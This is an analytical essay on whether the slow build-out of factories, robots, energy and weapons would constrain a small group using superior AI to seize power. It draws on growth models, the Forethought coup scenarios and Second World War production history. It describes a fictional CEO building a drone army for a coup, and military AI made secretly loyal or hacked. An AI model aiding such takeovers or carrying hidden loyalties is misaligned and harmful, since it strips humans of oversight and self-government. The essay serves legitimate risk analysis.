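# Physical assets as a limit on private power from AI: factories, robots, energy and weapons

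## Why physical assets may be the slowest step

AI-enabled concentration of power is the possibility that a few people could use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to gain lasting economic or political control over everyone else. Researchers who study it worry mostly about the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and senior military officers. Much of their work concerns who trains the most capable AI systems, who may use them and whose instructions the systems follow. But AI software alone cannot make a drone or occupy a parliament. To do such things, a group needs physical capital, meaning the buildings, machines, vehicles and infrastructure used in production. It also needs weapons if it means to coerce anyone.

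Physical assets take much longer to build than AI software takes to copy. A trained AI model is a computer file, so a company with spare chips can start another copy in minutes. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, put the lead time for a new power plant or high-tech factory at around one to three years, before any permit delays. The fastest case they cite, Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, took ten months. While this gap lasts, people with far better AI than anyone else would still have to wait for buildings, machines and electricity, which would give others time to notice and object. AI might narrow the gap by planning construction better or by staffing sites with robots. It is unclear how much of the delay would remain for people who lack the powers of a government, and much of the disagreement about this risk depends on the answer.

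### What the group would need

An AI-advantaged group is a few people who control AI systems clearly more capable than those available to anyone else, such as a chief executive and a handful of colleagues at a leading AI company. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives two reasons why such a group might form. A company whose AI can do AI research may pull far ahead of its rivals, and once AI replaces the company's own researchers, only a few executives may keep unrestricted access to the best systems. Such a group is a private actor, meaning a person, group or company without a state's powers to tax, requisition, license or conscript. A president with exclusive access to the best AI would have the same technical lead and could also draw on the state's powers.

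Factories would let the group turn designs into goods to sell or, if the goods are weapons, to use for force. The group could build a greenfield plant, on empty land, or retrofit (convert) an existing one. Both are build-outs, meaning the construction or expansion of physical capacity, and so is adding power supply or robot fleets. Robots would supply labour that cannot strike, resign or talk to a journalist. But robots also have to be manufactured, and so do their parts, such as the reducer in a typical robot joint, a precision gearbox that turns a motor's speed into force.

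Factories and data centres both need energy, and new supply depends on equipment such as turbines and transformers, which buyers must order many months or years ahead. Factories, data centres and power plants also need land. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a company at the technological frontier could buy land to secure the best places for power generation before others recognise their importance, leaving latecomers with little room.

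Of these assets, only weapons coerce people directly. Factories, robots and energy matter for coercion because, as Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, military power still rests on industrial capacity. A group could dominate markets without weapons, but it would need them to overthrow a government. It might need fewer than one would expect, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

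### The claim that AI could make a build-out fast and secret

Forethought argues that nobody can currently build a significant military force quickly or quietly. The work takes many people a long time, and a state would notice a private army and shut it down long before it could challenge national forces. AI could change this in two steps. First, a single AI project might put more cognitive labour into military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, which would speed up weapons design. Then, once AI can also do physical work, machines could design and manufacture the weapons. A project with no human staff would have far fewer people who could expose it.

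Forethought illustrates the argument with a fictional company. Its AI systems take over all AI development, and progress accelerates. They then automate other cognitive work and later physical work, replace all the company's employees and invent years' worth of technology in months. The company takes in trillions of dollars in revenue and investment and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders his robots to build an army of tiny drones to neutralise key military and government officials. He declares himself acting head of state while thousands of drones patrol the capital.

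All of this assumes AI far more capable than today's. Forethought assumes systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and that can control robots able to fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. Sixteen months later, in August 2026, Binder still judged current systems "not close" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human work at a competitive cost.

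Even if the assumption holds, two things about the scenario remain odd. First, it gives no timeline for building the huge industrial base, although the inventions arrive in months and construction is the step that faster thinking least obviously speeds up. Second, the base grows in public. A company that raises trillions of dollars and covers land with factories can hide only how it might use them, so an observer who counts factories will find them easily but learn very little about intent. Forethought's own remedy, which fits this problem, is for overseers to judge manufacturing machinery by what it could produce, whatever its stated function, and to watch most closely any autonomous factory that its owner could quickly and discreetly convert to military production.

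A project without workers still leaves other evidence. A building site is visible from above, and thermal imagery, which records emitted heat, can indicate whether a finished plant is running. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, and infer that someone could build such a stock quickly and secretively. But the volume of the finished drones does not show how many motors, batteries and assembly lines it would take to make some ten billion of them.

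Davidson described a smaller version of the idea to Filan in the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In this version, a head of state sets up a group of automated factories and quickly makes very powerful autonomous weapons that no official army has ever adopted. Davidson acknowledged that this depends on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about what superintelligent AI could achieve with relatively little physical infrastructure. A head of state might also pass the factories off as part of a military research project, but a private company would lack that cover unless the state had granted it.

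### Building, renting or buying, and commanding

The chief executive in Forethought's story builds the physical assets he uses. A real group might instead rent or buy existing capacity, or gain control of assets that other people still own. These approaches differ in how long they take and who else has to be involved.

Building a factory gives a group the most control, but the group must wait for all of the construction. Renting or buying one avoids most of that construction and requires negotiation instead. A contract manufacturer, which makes goods to another firm's design in its own factories, can begin once it has free production lines and the right tools and materials. The customer then depends on a supplier that sees the designs, employs its own people and can refuse an order or report it. Buying a factory removes the supplier, but the group still needs the workers until robots can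 replace them.

Command may not require the group to have any physical assets of its own. Forethought sets out four ways in which military AI could serve a coup, and in three of them the plotters use forces that the state has already deployed. The AI systems in those forces are designed to obey a single leader, are secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, or are hacked by an intruder. The pace then depends on how quickly armed forces adopt autonomous weapons, which the group may influence but does not set. The nearest corporate precedent, the "banana republic" case that Davidson pointed out to Filan, also falls under command. A fruit company arranged a military coup in a poor country, using soldiers who were already there.

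Arms makers own factories and have weapons in stock, but Davidson knew of none that had staged a coup. One reason he gave is that weapons need soldiers, who are trained by the military and strongly committed to the rule of law. The other is that several companies supply any large military, so they would all have to collude. He expects AI to weaken both obstacles, since weapons would no longer need soldiers and perhaps one, two or three companies would have the most powerful AI. If he is right about the past, soldiers' loyalty to the law has restrained industrial firms more than any shortage of machinery has. Physical assets would become the slowest step only because AI had made the other steps so much easier. They could then be the main obstacle for a company that does not already own an industrial base.

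### Start-up delay and growth rate

How long a build-out takes depends on its start-up delay and its doubling time. The start-up delay is the time before new capacity produces anything. The doubling time is how long a stock, such as robots or machinery, takes to double once growth is under way. AI could shorten either without much affecting the other.

Suppose a group needs 24 months to open its first plant, which then makes 100 robots a month, and output doubles every 12 months after that. These figures are invented. The table gives the number of months from the decision to build until the group reaches a given monthly output, first without help from AI and then with AI that halves either the time to open the plant or the doubling time.

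| Robots per month | No help from AI | Start-up delay halved | Doubling time halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 36 months | 24 months | 30 months |
| 400 | 48 months | 36 months | 36 months |
| 1,600 | 72 months | 60 months | 48 months |

If a group hoped to outproduce whole countries, the doubling time of its factories would matter more than the start-up delay. For a more modest target, such as just enough force to seize a capital, the delay before the first plant opens would matter more, so estimates of long-run growth are a poor guide to that case.

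This distinction bears on MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim that a non-state actor could potentially build a new automated military from scratch, and that a company at the technological frontier could do so very rapidly. The speed depends on the industrial explosion, Forethought's term for ever faster growth once automated factories can build more automated factories. In their worked example, factories take two years to reproduce themselves and three-quarters of them are making more factories at any time, so the number of factories grows by 75% every two years and doubles roughly every two and a half. But the example assumes that automated factories already exist. Elsewhere they expect a relatively gradual start, because people would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots.

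Binder similarly finds in his modelling that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, but that overall production would take several years to double from today's base, which has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. But he models a whole economy in an investment boom. A single private group could start sooner than average by outbidding other buyers for scarce tools, though it could also face competing bids from every other investor.

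### What a state can do that a private actor cannot

A state can raise money through taxes, requisition land and factories or direct them to make different goods, issue itself the permits that others must wait for, conscript people, and keep a project secret by law. A private actor needs consent at nearly every one of these points, from investors, sellers of land and equipment, permit offices, and workers for as long as it employs any. It also answers to courts and regulators, and an alarmed government could stop construction or, as in Forethought's scenario, try to break up the company.

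The advantage is larger for some states than for others. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that such governments could gain one because they can hold down consumption to reinvest more and may be more willing to ignore environmental rules.

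Small groups can decide faster than governments and act as one, because they have no legislature to persuade or ministries to reconcile. Davidson told Filan that in practice there are few effective checks on the chief executives of AI companies. He added that a company has exclusive access to its own AI by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene heavily in its development to get the same access. Public bodies also often keep to fixed timetables. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that the American drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give 15 days' public notice. A government might therefore respond late to a private build-out even if it noticed it in time.

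Fast decisions, however, speed up only the steps that the group itself controls, not the delivery of a transformer. Secrecy is a further difficulty. Davidson contrasts a president, who can pursue an AI-enabled coup openly and claim a legitimate reason for each move, with a company that plants hidden loyalties in its AI models and must fear that someone will discover them years later. A factory with a hidden purpose would carry a similar risk, and it would be harder to get rid of than an AI model.

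### The kinds of evidence

So far as outsiders know, no AI-advantaged group has tried to turn its lead into physical power, so the evidence on how long a private build-out would take and who would notice it is indirect. It includes economic models of self-expanding industry, histories of how quickly governments converted civilian plants to war production, and company reports of how long factories, robots, data centres and power stations take to build. There are also trials of AI on physical tasks, business records of contract manufacturing, satellite images, permit and trade records, studies of coups, and forecasts. Davidson calls the company-led coup "necessarily more of a speculative idea" because it has no comparable precedent. War production had a state behind it, so it probably suggests a faster build-out than a private actor could manage. Today's build times come from companies using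 today's AI, and may overstate how long a group with much better systems would need. The growth models assume machines that nobody has yet built.

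## What growth models say about self-expanding industry

Today, factories can make more machines but not more workers to run them, which limits industrial growth. An industrial explosion would remove that limit, and several researchers have estimated how fast industry could then grow. They assume AI that controls machines about as well as people do. Nearly all of them model a whole economy, so their results need adjusting before they apply to one private group.

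### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, who still do the physical jobs. Then robots and other machines replace the workers, and factories can build more factories without human help. In the last stage, nanotechnology, very small machines build a wide range of structures. Davidson and MacAskill have since called this stage atomically precise manufacturing.

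The stage of AI-directed labour needs little new hardware. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would watch them, advise each one in real time and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, as a one-off gain. They multiply three factors:

- More productive workers would give about 2x. American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
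- Better-run organisations would give about 3x, since top firms are about three times as productive as the mean.
- More manual workers would give about 2x, if office workers whose jobs AI had taken moved into physical work.

The factors multiply to 12, which the paper rounds to 10. This looks high to me only because the factors overlap. Top firms do well partly because they employ the best workers, and twice as many labourers would not produce twice as much without more machines.

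The productivity gap between plants may also be smaller than Davidson and Hadshar suppose. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026), from the technical series behind Binder's essay, cites US statistics showing that a plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. It attributes only about a third of the spread between plants to things AI could plausibly fix, such as management. A private group would also struggle to capture the gains from this stage, because other firms would still own the factories and the workers could leave.

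### Two estimates of the first doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar next estimate how long fully autonomous industry would take to double its stock of robots and other machines, given today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

One estimate of how quickly industry could double divides the value of a factory's buildings and machines by the value the factory adds each year, meaning its sales minus the materials and services it buys. A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion a year could pay for a copy of itself in a year. For all US manufacturing, Forethought cites US Bureau of Economic Analysis figures of $2.6 billion of value added in 2022 and $5.4 billion of physical capital. Both must be slips for trillions, since the agency's data put private equipment and structures across the whole economy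 at about $27 trillion. The ratio is the same either way and gives a doubling time of about two years. Davidson and Hadshar then suppose that superhuman management could cut this by a factor of two to four, and settle on a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work day and night, tripling output, and they assume it would also be twice as productive as the average worker, so it would earn $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

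Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short a doubling time, because doubling the robot population also requires new factories. A robot's price today includes only a small yearly share of the factory's cost, which the owner may spread over ten years. If robots doubled every year, that share would be ten times as large. Factories also take a year or two to build, and a five-month doubling time would leave only weeks. Both problems become minor at a doubling time of about two years, so Davidson and Hadshar raise their estimate to between one and two years. They then suggest that AI might halve the cost of a robot by replacing the human thinking that goes into making it, which brings the estimate back down to about a year or less.

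Both methods start with a doubling time of about two years and reach one year only by guessing how much AI would save. Davidson and Hadshar are not fully settled on one year, since their appendix ends with initial doubling times of "a few years". They expect growth to speed up later because robots should become cheaper as factories make more of them. They estimate from cost data in other industries that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

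Another weakness of the factory estimate is that it uses figures for US manufacturing. These include factories making goods such as biscuits and trousers, which an industry that copied itself would not need, and leave out the mines, power stations and builders it would depend on.

### How input-output tables yield a growth rate

Input-output analysis deals with this problem by recording what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining it buys. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project America's steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used it to study how fast industry could mobilise again.

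The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. In an invented economy with one industry, machines are used to make more machines. Out of each dollar of output, 45 cents pay for materials and 5 cents pay to replace worn equipment, which leaves 50 cents for expansion. If the industry needs $1 of equipment to produce $1 of output a year, it can grow at a rate of 0.5 a year and double in about 1.4 years. If it needs $2 of equipment, it grows half as fast.

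With hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping becomes

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists the output of every industry. *A* gives the materials that each industry uses up per dollar of output, *D* the equipment it wears out and *B* the equipment it needs, and *g* is the growth rate. The left side is everything the economy makes and the right side is everything it uses. Only one mix of industries lets all of them grow together at the highest possible rate, called the von Neumann growth rate. That mix contains far more machinery, metal and construction than today's economy and far fewer consumer goods. The economy's doubling time is 0.69 divided by *g*.

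Binder applies this to the American tables for 2017 in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), adding two industries that replace human labour. One makes $30,000 robot bodies, each of which does the work of about four full-time employees because it hardly ever stops. The tables include no such industry, so he combines the requirements of the machinery, electronics, vehicle and electrical equipment industries. The other runs data centres, where each server replaces about 130 workers and costs $425,000, including its share of the building. The figure of 130 workers depends on an estimate of how much computation matches a human brain, and plausible estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand.

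The yearly doubling in Binder's August 2026 essay comes from applying the same method to 402 industries, using American production methods of 2017. With construction delays, he puts the doubling time at well under two years. The table shows how the doubling time changes with the assumptions. The last two rows come from the August essay and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, and the others from the 2017 calculation.

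| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Robots and chips replace all labour, and plants keep their present hours | about 15 months |
| Plants run as hard as they could in a national emergency | about 11 months |
| As above, with costlier mining and delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment | about 14 months |
| Same delays and mining costs, with plants running every hour of the week | about 9 months |
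| Half of all output goes to consumption | about 20 months |
| Production methods redesigned for an economy without human workers | 4 to 8 months |

The cost of the robots makes little difference to growth. If labour were free, the growth rate would rise only from 0.56 to 0.61 a year. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in just over two years. The payback time of a humanoid robot is a poor guide to how fast industry can grow. In Binder's figures, a robot body pays for itself in six weeks, but the economy that makes it takes about a year to double because it must also expand its mines, power stations and machine shops.

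Delays matter much more, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* explains why with a simple formula. If capital would grow at rate *a* without any delay, and new capital takes *L* years to start work, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *a* · e^(−*gL*)

Suppose *a* is 0.8, so that industry would double in about 10 months without delay. A two-year delay would stretch that to 22 months. If AI then made every machine twice as productive, the doubling time would fall only to about 15 months. Better management or cleverer designs would speed up growth less for a group that is waiting for buildings than for one that already has them.

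Binder's delays are also shorter than those a private buyer would face, because *Part 3* counts the time it takes to make a turbine or transformer but not the years a customer may spend in the order queue. Its scenario for advanced AI also removes all regulatory time. The model covers 402 industries, but its figures for how much capital each industry needs cover only about 70 broader groups. However, Binder finds comparable growth rates in other rich countries, so the result does not seem to be specific to the American tables.

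### Why the first doubling would take several years

The yearly doubling describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which today's economy does not. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (Binder, 2026) models the shift to that mix with 71 industries and an imaginary planner who steers investment towards the fastest growth while keeping living standards at their present level. Machinery and metals double within months, because the United States makes little of either compared with what rapid growth would demand. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important sectors, since they are already large and need a lot of capital to expand. Their first doubling takes about four years and the second about two more. With a low savings rate of 30% and a one-year delay on new capital, the first doubling takes almost seven years.

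Raising the saving rate above about 70% of output does not speed up growth, because the industries that make machines can expand only so fast. Scrapping or converting existing buildings and equipment saves a few months at most, since people still use most of them and much of the rest is housing.

A simpler calculation in the same work comes closer to the case of a private group. Investors put a fixed share of national output each year into a separate, fully automated sector, which buys what it needs from the ordinary economy and reinvests everything it makes. If they put in 13% of output, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in 0.1%, less than a hundredth as much, it doubles in about twelve years.

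Matching the whole American economy is an extreme goal, however. US output is about $30 trillion a year, so investing 0.1% of it means investing $30 billion a year. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, the automated sector would have about $250 billion of capital after three years and about $900 billion after five. It would then be a very large company, though its investors would have put in only $150 billion. The calculation assumes that the sector can buy whatever it needs at today's prices and put it to work at once.

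### One company against the rest of the world

In an appendix to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson tests whether a single company could come to produce more than everyone else combined. He uses half of world output as the threshold because growth would probably speed up as an economy got larger. An economy below half could not outgrow the others just by cutting itself off, since they could trade with one another and form the larger, faster-growing bloc.

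In Davidson's scenario, the company first gains a monopoly on the most capable AI, perhaps by automating its own research and buying up most of the world's AI chips. It then controls nearly all of the world's thinking work, but still has to acquire more than half of the physical capital before a rival catches up. It cannot buy that much. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, so even spending $1 trillion a year, more than the US government spends on physical capital, would buy only about 0.25% of it annually. The company must therefore buy some capital and use it to produce more.

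He assumes, generously, that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months left. Growing from $1 trillion to $400 trillion takes about 8.6 doublings, so the capital must double about once a month. The table applies other doubling times to the same starting point, with no growth in the rest of the world, which favours the company.

| Doubling time | Capital after nine months | Share of $400 trillion | Time to pass $400 trillion |
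|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $1.7 trillion | 0.4% | 8.6 years |
| 6 months | $2.8 trillion | 0.7% | 4.3 years |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2% | 2.2 years |
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 128% | 8.6 months |

Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year, which would leave the company far short. He concluded that the outcome was plausible but unlikely.

The threshold for outgrowing the world is much higher than a group would need for many other purposes, including becoming the world's largest manufacturer. US manufacturing has $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which a company starting with $1 trillion would match after about 2.4 doublings. That would take about two and a half years if its capital doubled every year, or about seven months if it doubled every three months.

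### Kokotajlo's reply and Davidson's revision

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thought Davidson was too cautious. The two argued in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the version of the essay posted on the forum LessWrong. Davidson had given most weight to the spread of know-how, since laggards can copy what a leader has to invent. Kokotajlo replied that copying happens at human speed. If AI made one country's technology advance a hundred times faster than normal, engineers elsewhere would still need months to take a new product apart and understand it, and by then it would be obsolete. Secrets would also stop leaking once AI had replaced the people who knew them. He was building on an argument from historical cases that he had made six years earlier (Kokotajlo 2019).

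Kokotajlo thought even one company might outgrow everyone else. It would sell software, drugs and other products, spend the money on materials and labour, and use those to start a self-sustaining robot economy. He put the chance that superintelligent AI could design and build something like nanobots in under three months between 5% and 50%. Davidson agreed it was above 5%.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about rivals. Davidson imagined that other countries would have powerful AI too, either their own or licensed from competing American firms, and that AI would speed up copying as much as inventing. Kokotajlo expected nobody else to have comparable AI until it was too late, and suspected that the leader would use its advantage to hold rivals back.

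Another commenter prompted Davidson's revision by asking why his calculation used the doubling time just after AGI. Davidson explained that he had expected the rest of the world to catch up in AI while it still owned more factories. It would then produce more machines, learn more from producing them and pull ahead. But this assumes that the number of machines made limits how fast their makers improve them, and much smarter AI might learn more from each one. In a note added to the Forethought essay, he now bases the doubling time on the AI that would exist just after a software intelligence explosion, a period of rapid progress in which AI improves its own software without needing more chips.

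In the comments he suggested more plausible inputs: a lead of about six months, about $250 billion of capital, and robots that double every month and then faster still. The result depends on the last condition. At a steady monthly doubling, $250 billion would become $16 trillion in six months, or 4% of the world's capital. If the growth rate itself doubled after every three doublings, the company would pass the world's total of $400 trillion in four to six months. Davidson still bet against the company on economic grounds, though less confidently than before. The input-output estimates don't support monthly doubling, since they give doubling times of four to eight months even with redesigned production methods. Monthly doubling also depends on physical technology that does not yet exist.

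### Suppliers, know-how and missing engineering

The models of self-copying industry describe closed economies that make everything they use. No country does this today, as Davidson points out, and making advanced chips involves essential steps in many countries. He supposes that a leading country could cut off trade, accept a temporary threefold fall in output and still win. A company would start in a much worse position, since most firms buy nearly everything they use.

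Davidson's main example in his exchange with Kokotajlo is ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. ASML could demand a large share of the profits from an AI company, or wait six months and deal with a rival AI company. Kokotajlo answered that the AI company could buy ASML, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to help build competing machines within six months. Davidson doubted that timetable, because ASML's plant contains many years' worth of its suppliers' output and much of its knowledge is in people's heads. Binder thinks chips are too small a share of total capital to hold back growth. But when commenters on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* pressed him, he said he had not investigated this in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector.

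This objection is strong against a group that wants to break away from the world economy and weaker against one that keeps trading, though the trading group still depends on its suppliers.

Competing bids from other investors would also raise the price of the group's first capital, since Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at the start of the boom. A secret lead in AI would help with this only until other investors understood what was coming.

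The economists Jones and Tonetti raise a broader doubt with a model of automation in which every task is essential. Even infinite output of some tasks leaves total production finite, because the weakest links limit it. Binder replies that people could do whatever machines could not. If humans still had to handle one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. That argument works for an economy, but a private group would have to hire those workers, and would again depend on people who can strike, resign or talk.

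In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They still thought high confidence in such growth was unwarranted, and they left open several questions, including physical bottlenecks in production.

None of these models describes how anyone would build the machines. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. Epoch AI proposes picking one technology, stating exactly what the AI can do and how many copies are running, and then estimating the time and resources needed to develop it. It considers measures such as GDP poor proxies for this.

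Epoch AI also regards biological growth rates as weak evidence. That weakens the case for the upper end of Davidson and Hadshar's range, which they base on fruit flies doubling in days and rats in about six weeks. They infer that machines might eventually double in days or weeks too. Animals show that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but they don't show how to build a factory that can.

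Epoch AI could name only one public example of the proposed kind of work, Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which an economy with abundant robot labour could double in a matter of weeks. An equivalent study for this subject would start with a specific stock of drones or robots and work back through the motors, batteries, machine tools and power needed to make it.

### From a whole economy to one private group

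A small group could in some ways grow faster than Binder's economy. His growth rate applies to a system that must expand its own mines and power stations as well as everything else. A company that uses a tiny share of the world's steel and electricity can buy both from existing suppliers and put its money into the parts that multiply fastest. Doubling a country's electricity takes four years, but that would not limit a firm that needs a thousandth of it, unless the firm wanted all of that power in one place. The advantage shrinks as the group grows, and if it aimed to rival a large country, it would be limited by the same slow sectors as everyone else.

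In other ways the models make expansion look too easy for a private company. The planner in Binder's transition model can direct every industry, which makes it more like a wartime government than a chief executive. Davidson set aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force. The company he describes also needs its own government not to intervene, although he notes that a government would have strong national security reasons to act.

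Economic size also does not translate directly into coercive power. In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. The United States can dominate neither, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson replied that a large enough technological lead might eventually remove that protection. A private group without such a lead could own more factories than any rival and still be unable to coerce a nuclear-armed state, including the one where its factories are.

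The models are least informative about the start-up delay. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* begins with a mature automated economy. Binder acknowledges that in practice investors might take time to redirect their money, and that early construction could be slower while automated methods were still new.

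## How fast industry has switched to war production

War is the closest historical parallel to the sudden, almost unlimited demand that an industrial explosion would create. Wartime production also gives evidence on the start-up delay, which the growth models mostly leave out, because governments wanted weapons long before the factories to make them existed. Governments paid for most wartime expansions and forced some of them, so it matters in each case how much of the speed came from money and how much from compulsion.

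### Growth before and after a shock

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, compares how fast output grew before and after a sudden rise in demand in six cases. It expresses growth as a yearly multiplier, so 2x means that output doubles in a year. The speed-up is the later multiplier divided by the earlier one, which for American fighter planes is 2.8 divided by 1.25, or about 2.2. The multipliers in the table come from the report, and the last two columns are calculated from them. FPV (first-person-view) drones are small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera.

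| Case | Before | After | Speed-up | Doubling time after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0x | 4.65x | 4.7 | 5 months |
| FPV drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 | 30 months |
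| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0x | 1.7x | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks speed up growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times "in the most comparable cases". That range covers four of the six rows, leaving out rubber at the top and FPV drones at the bottom. They apply it to a product by multiplying the product's present growth by the speed-up. Output of four-legged robots, for example, now grows about 2.3x a year, doubling every 10 months. A shock of the same size would raise that growth to between 3.2x and 5x a year, and output would double every five to eight months.

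The speed-up is a poor guide on its own. Shells and American tanks both have a speed-up of 1.7, yet shell output took 16 months to double and tank output took six. The doubling time after the shock is more relevant to a private group starting with an empty site, which has no earlier growth rate to multiply. Even the doubling time leaves out how long it takes to get started. Synthetic rubber grew fastest, but Denain and Rivière note that the industry took four years to build from almost nothing, with huge sums of government money.

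These figures are for factories run by ordinary engineers and managers, so they don't allow for help from AI. The wartime cases may be either too optimistic or too pessimistic as a guide to robot production. Demand for a machine that could do most manual work might exceed any wartime demand, but governments might not redirect whole industries to meet it.

### Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run

Ford's plant at Willow Run, Michigan, illustrates what took time in the switch to war production. In October 1940 William Knudsen, a car executive helping to direct American arms production, asked car makers to produce bomber parts. The army then chose Ford to make parts for the B-24, a four-engined bomber, at a new plant, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Ford wanted to build whole bombers on an assembly line. The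 government at first rejected the idea, but on 3 March 1941 Ford won a $480 million contract for 1,200 sets of parts and 800 complete aircraft, according to Business Insider.

Ford broke ground on the Willow Run bomber plant in April 1941, on farmland Henry Ford owned, according to Mac's Motor City Garage's *Video Inside the Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant*. Within weeks President Roosevelt accepted a programme of 500 heavy bombers a month, and planners tripled the size of the unfinished plant. The plant started making parts that September and produced its first complete bombers a year later, 18 months after the contract.

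Mass production took much longer. In September 1943 the army's Materiel Command, which bought the aircraft, despaired of Ford's schedule and seriously suggested that the government take over management of the plant. The War Department instead put heavy pressure on the company, which apparently worked. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a museum account, reports that the plant produced 453 aircraft in 468 working hours in April 1944, about one an hour, the rate Ford had promised. The official history gives a peak of 428 bombers a month in August 1944, so the museum's figure may include sets of parts for other plants to assemble. By either account, Willow Run reached full output more than three years after the contract.

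Much of the delay came from the aircraft's unsettled design. When the army decided to have several firms build the B-24, its designer had completed only seven and delivered three, according to Quigley, writing for Warfare History Network. Ford's methods depended on a fixed design, but the government kept changing it, and each change required slow, expensive alterations to the assembly line. The army eventually learned to make many of the changes after the aircraft left the factory. By the end of the war it had used 28 modification centres, which at their peak employed more than 45,000 people.

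Other causes affected the whole industry. *The Production Record*, the next chapter of the official history, describes shortages of machine tools, aluminium, skilled workers and managers. A bomber plant in Omaha had only half its machine tools on the date it was due to have them all. So many workers left aircraft firms in 1942 that the firms hired 2,100 for every 1,000 they added to their workforce. The five largest airframe makers grew from an average of 3,500 employees each in 1938 to more than 100,000 in 1943. The time they took to expand their management was one of the main limits on this growth, according to a study the chapter quotes.

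An AI-advantaged group would probably have the least trouble with that last shortage, since AI would do planning, scheduling and engineering first. Better AI might also redesign tooling faster each time the product changed. But the group would still have to wait for aluminium and machine tools to be produced.

Willow Run was a greenfield plant. What Ford converted was its staff and its methods. The official history gives average times for plants of several kinds, which allow a comparison with retrofits:

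| What the firm did | Average time to full output |
|---|---|
| Built a new aircraft assembly plant | 31 months, including 18 to the first acceptable aircraft |
| Switched a working plant to a different aircraft | 28 months |
| Built a new engine plant | 23 months |
| Converted a car-engine factory to aircraft engines | about 23 months |
| Expanded a plant already in production | 21 months |

Converting a car-engine factory saved no time over building a new engine plant, because the special machinery took about as long to make as the building took to put up. In other cases, conversion was usually quicker. The age and type of the machines in a building therefore matter more than the building itself when estimating how long a private group would need to start production.

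All these times are for aircraft that engineers had already designed. Every type that the American air force flew in the war was in production or development before Pearl Harbor, according to *AAF Aircraft of World War II*, from the same official history. A new design rarely took less than three years from conception to use, and often took five or more. A group that wanted a new weapon would need that development time as well, minus any time AI could save.

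### What money bought and what compulsion added

Before America entered the war, Britain and France were large customers of its aircraft industry but had no authority over it, so their position was in some ways like that of a rich private buyer. By February 1941 they had committed about $123 million to expanding American plants, and their orders had roughly quadrupled the country's capacity to make aircraft engines. Most of that increase came before Washington began its own large programme in June 1940. The official history estimates that the money made American production peak up to a year earlier.

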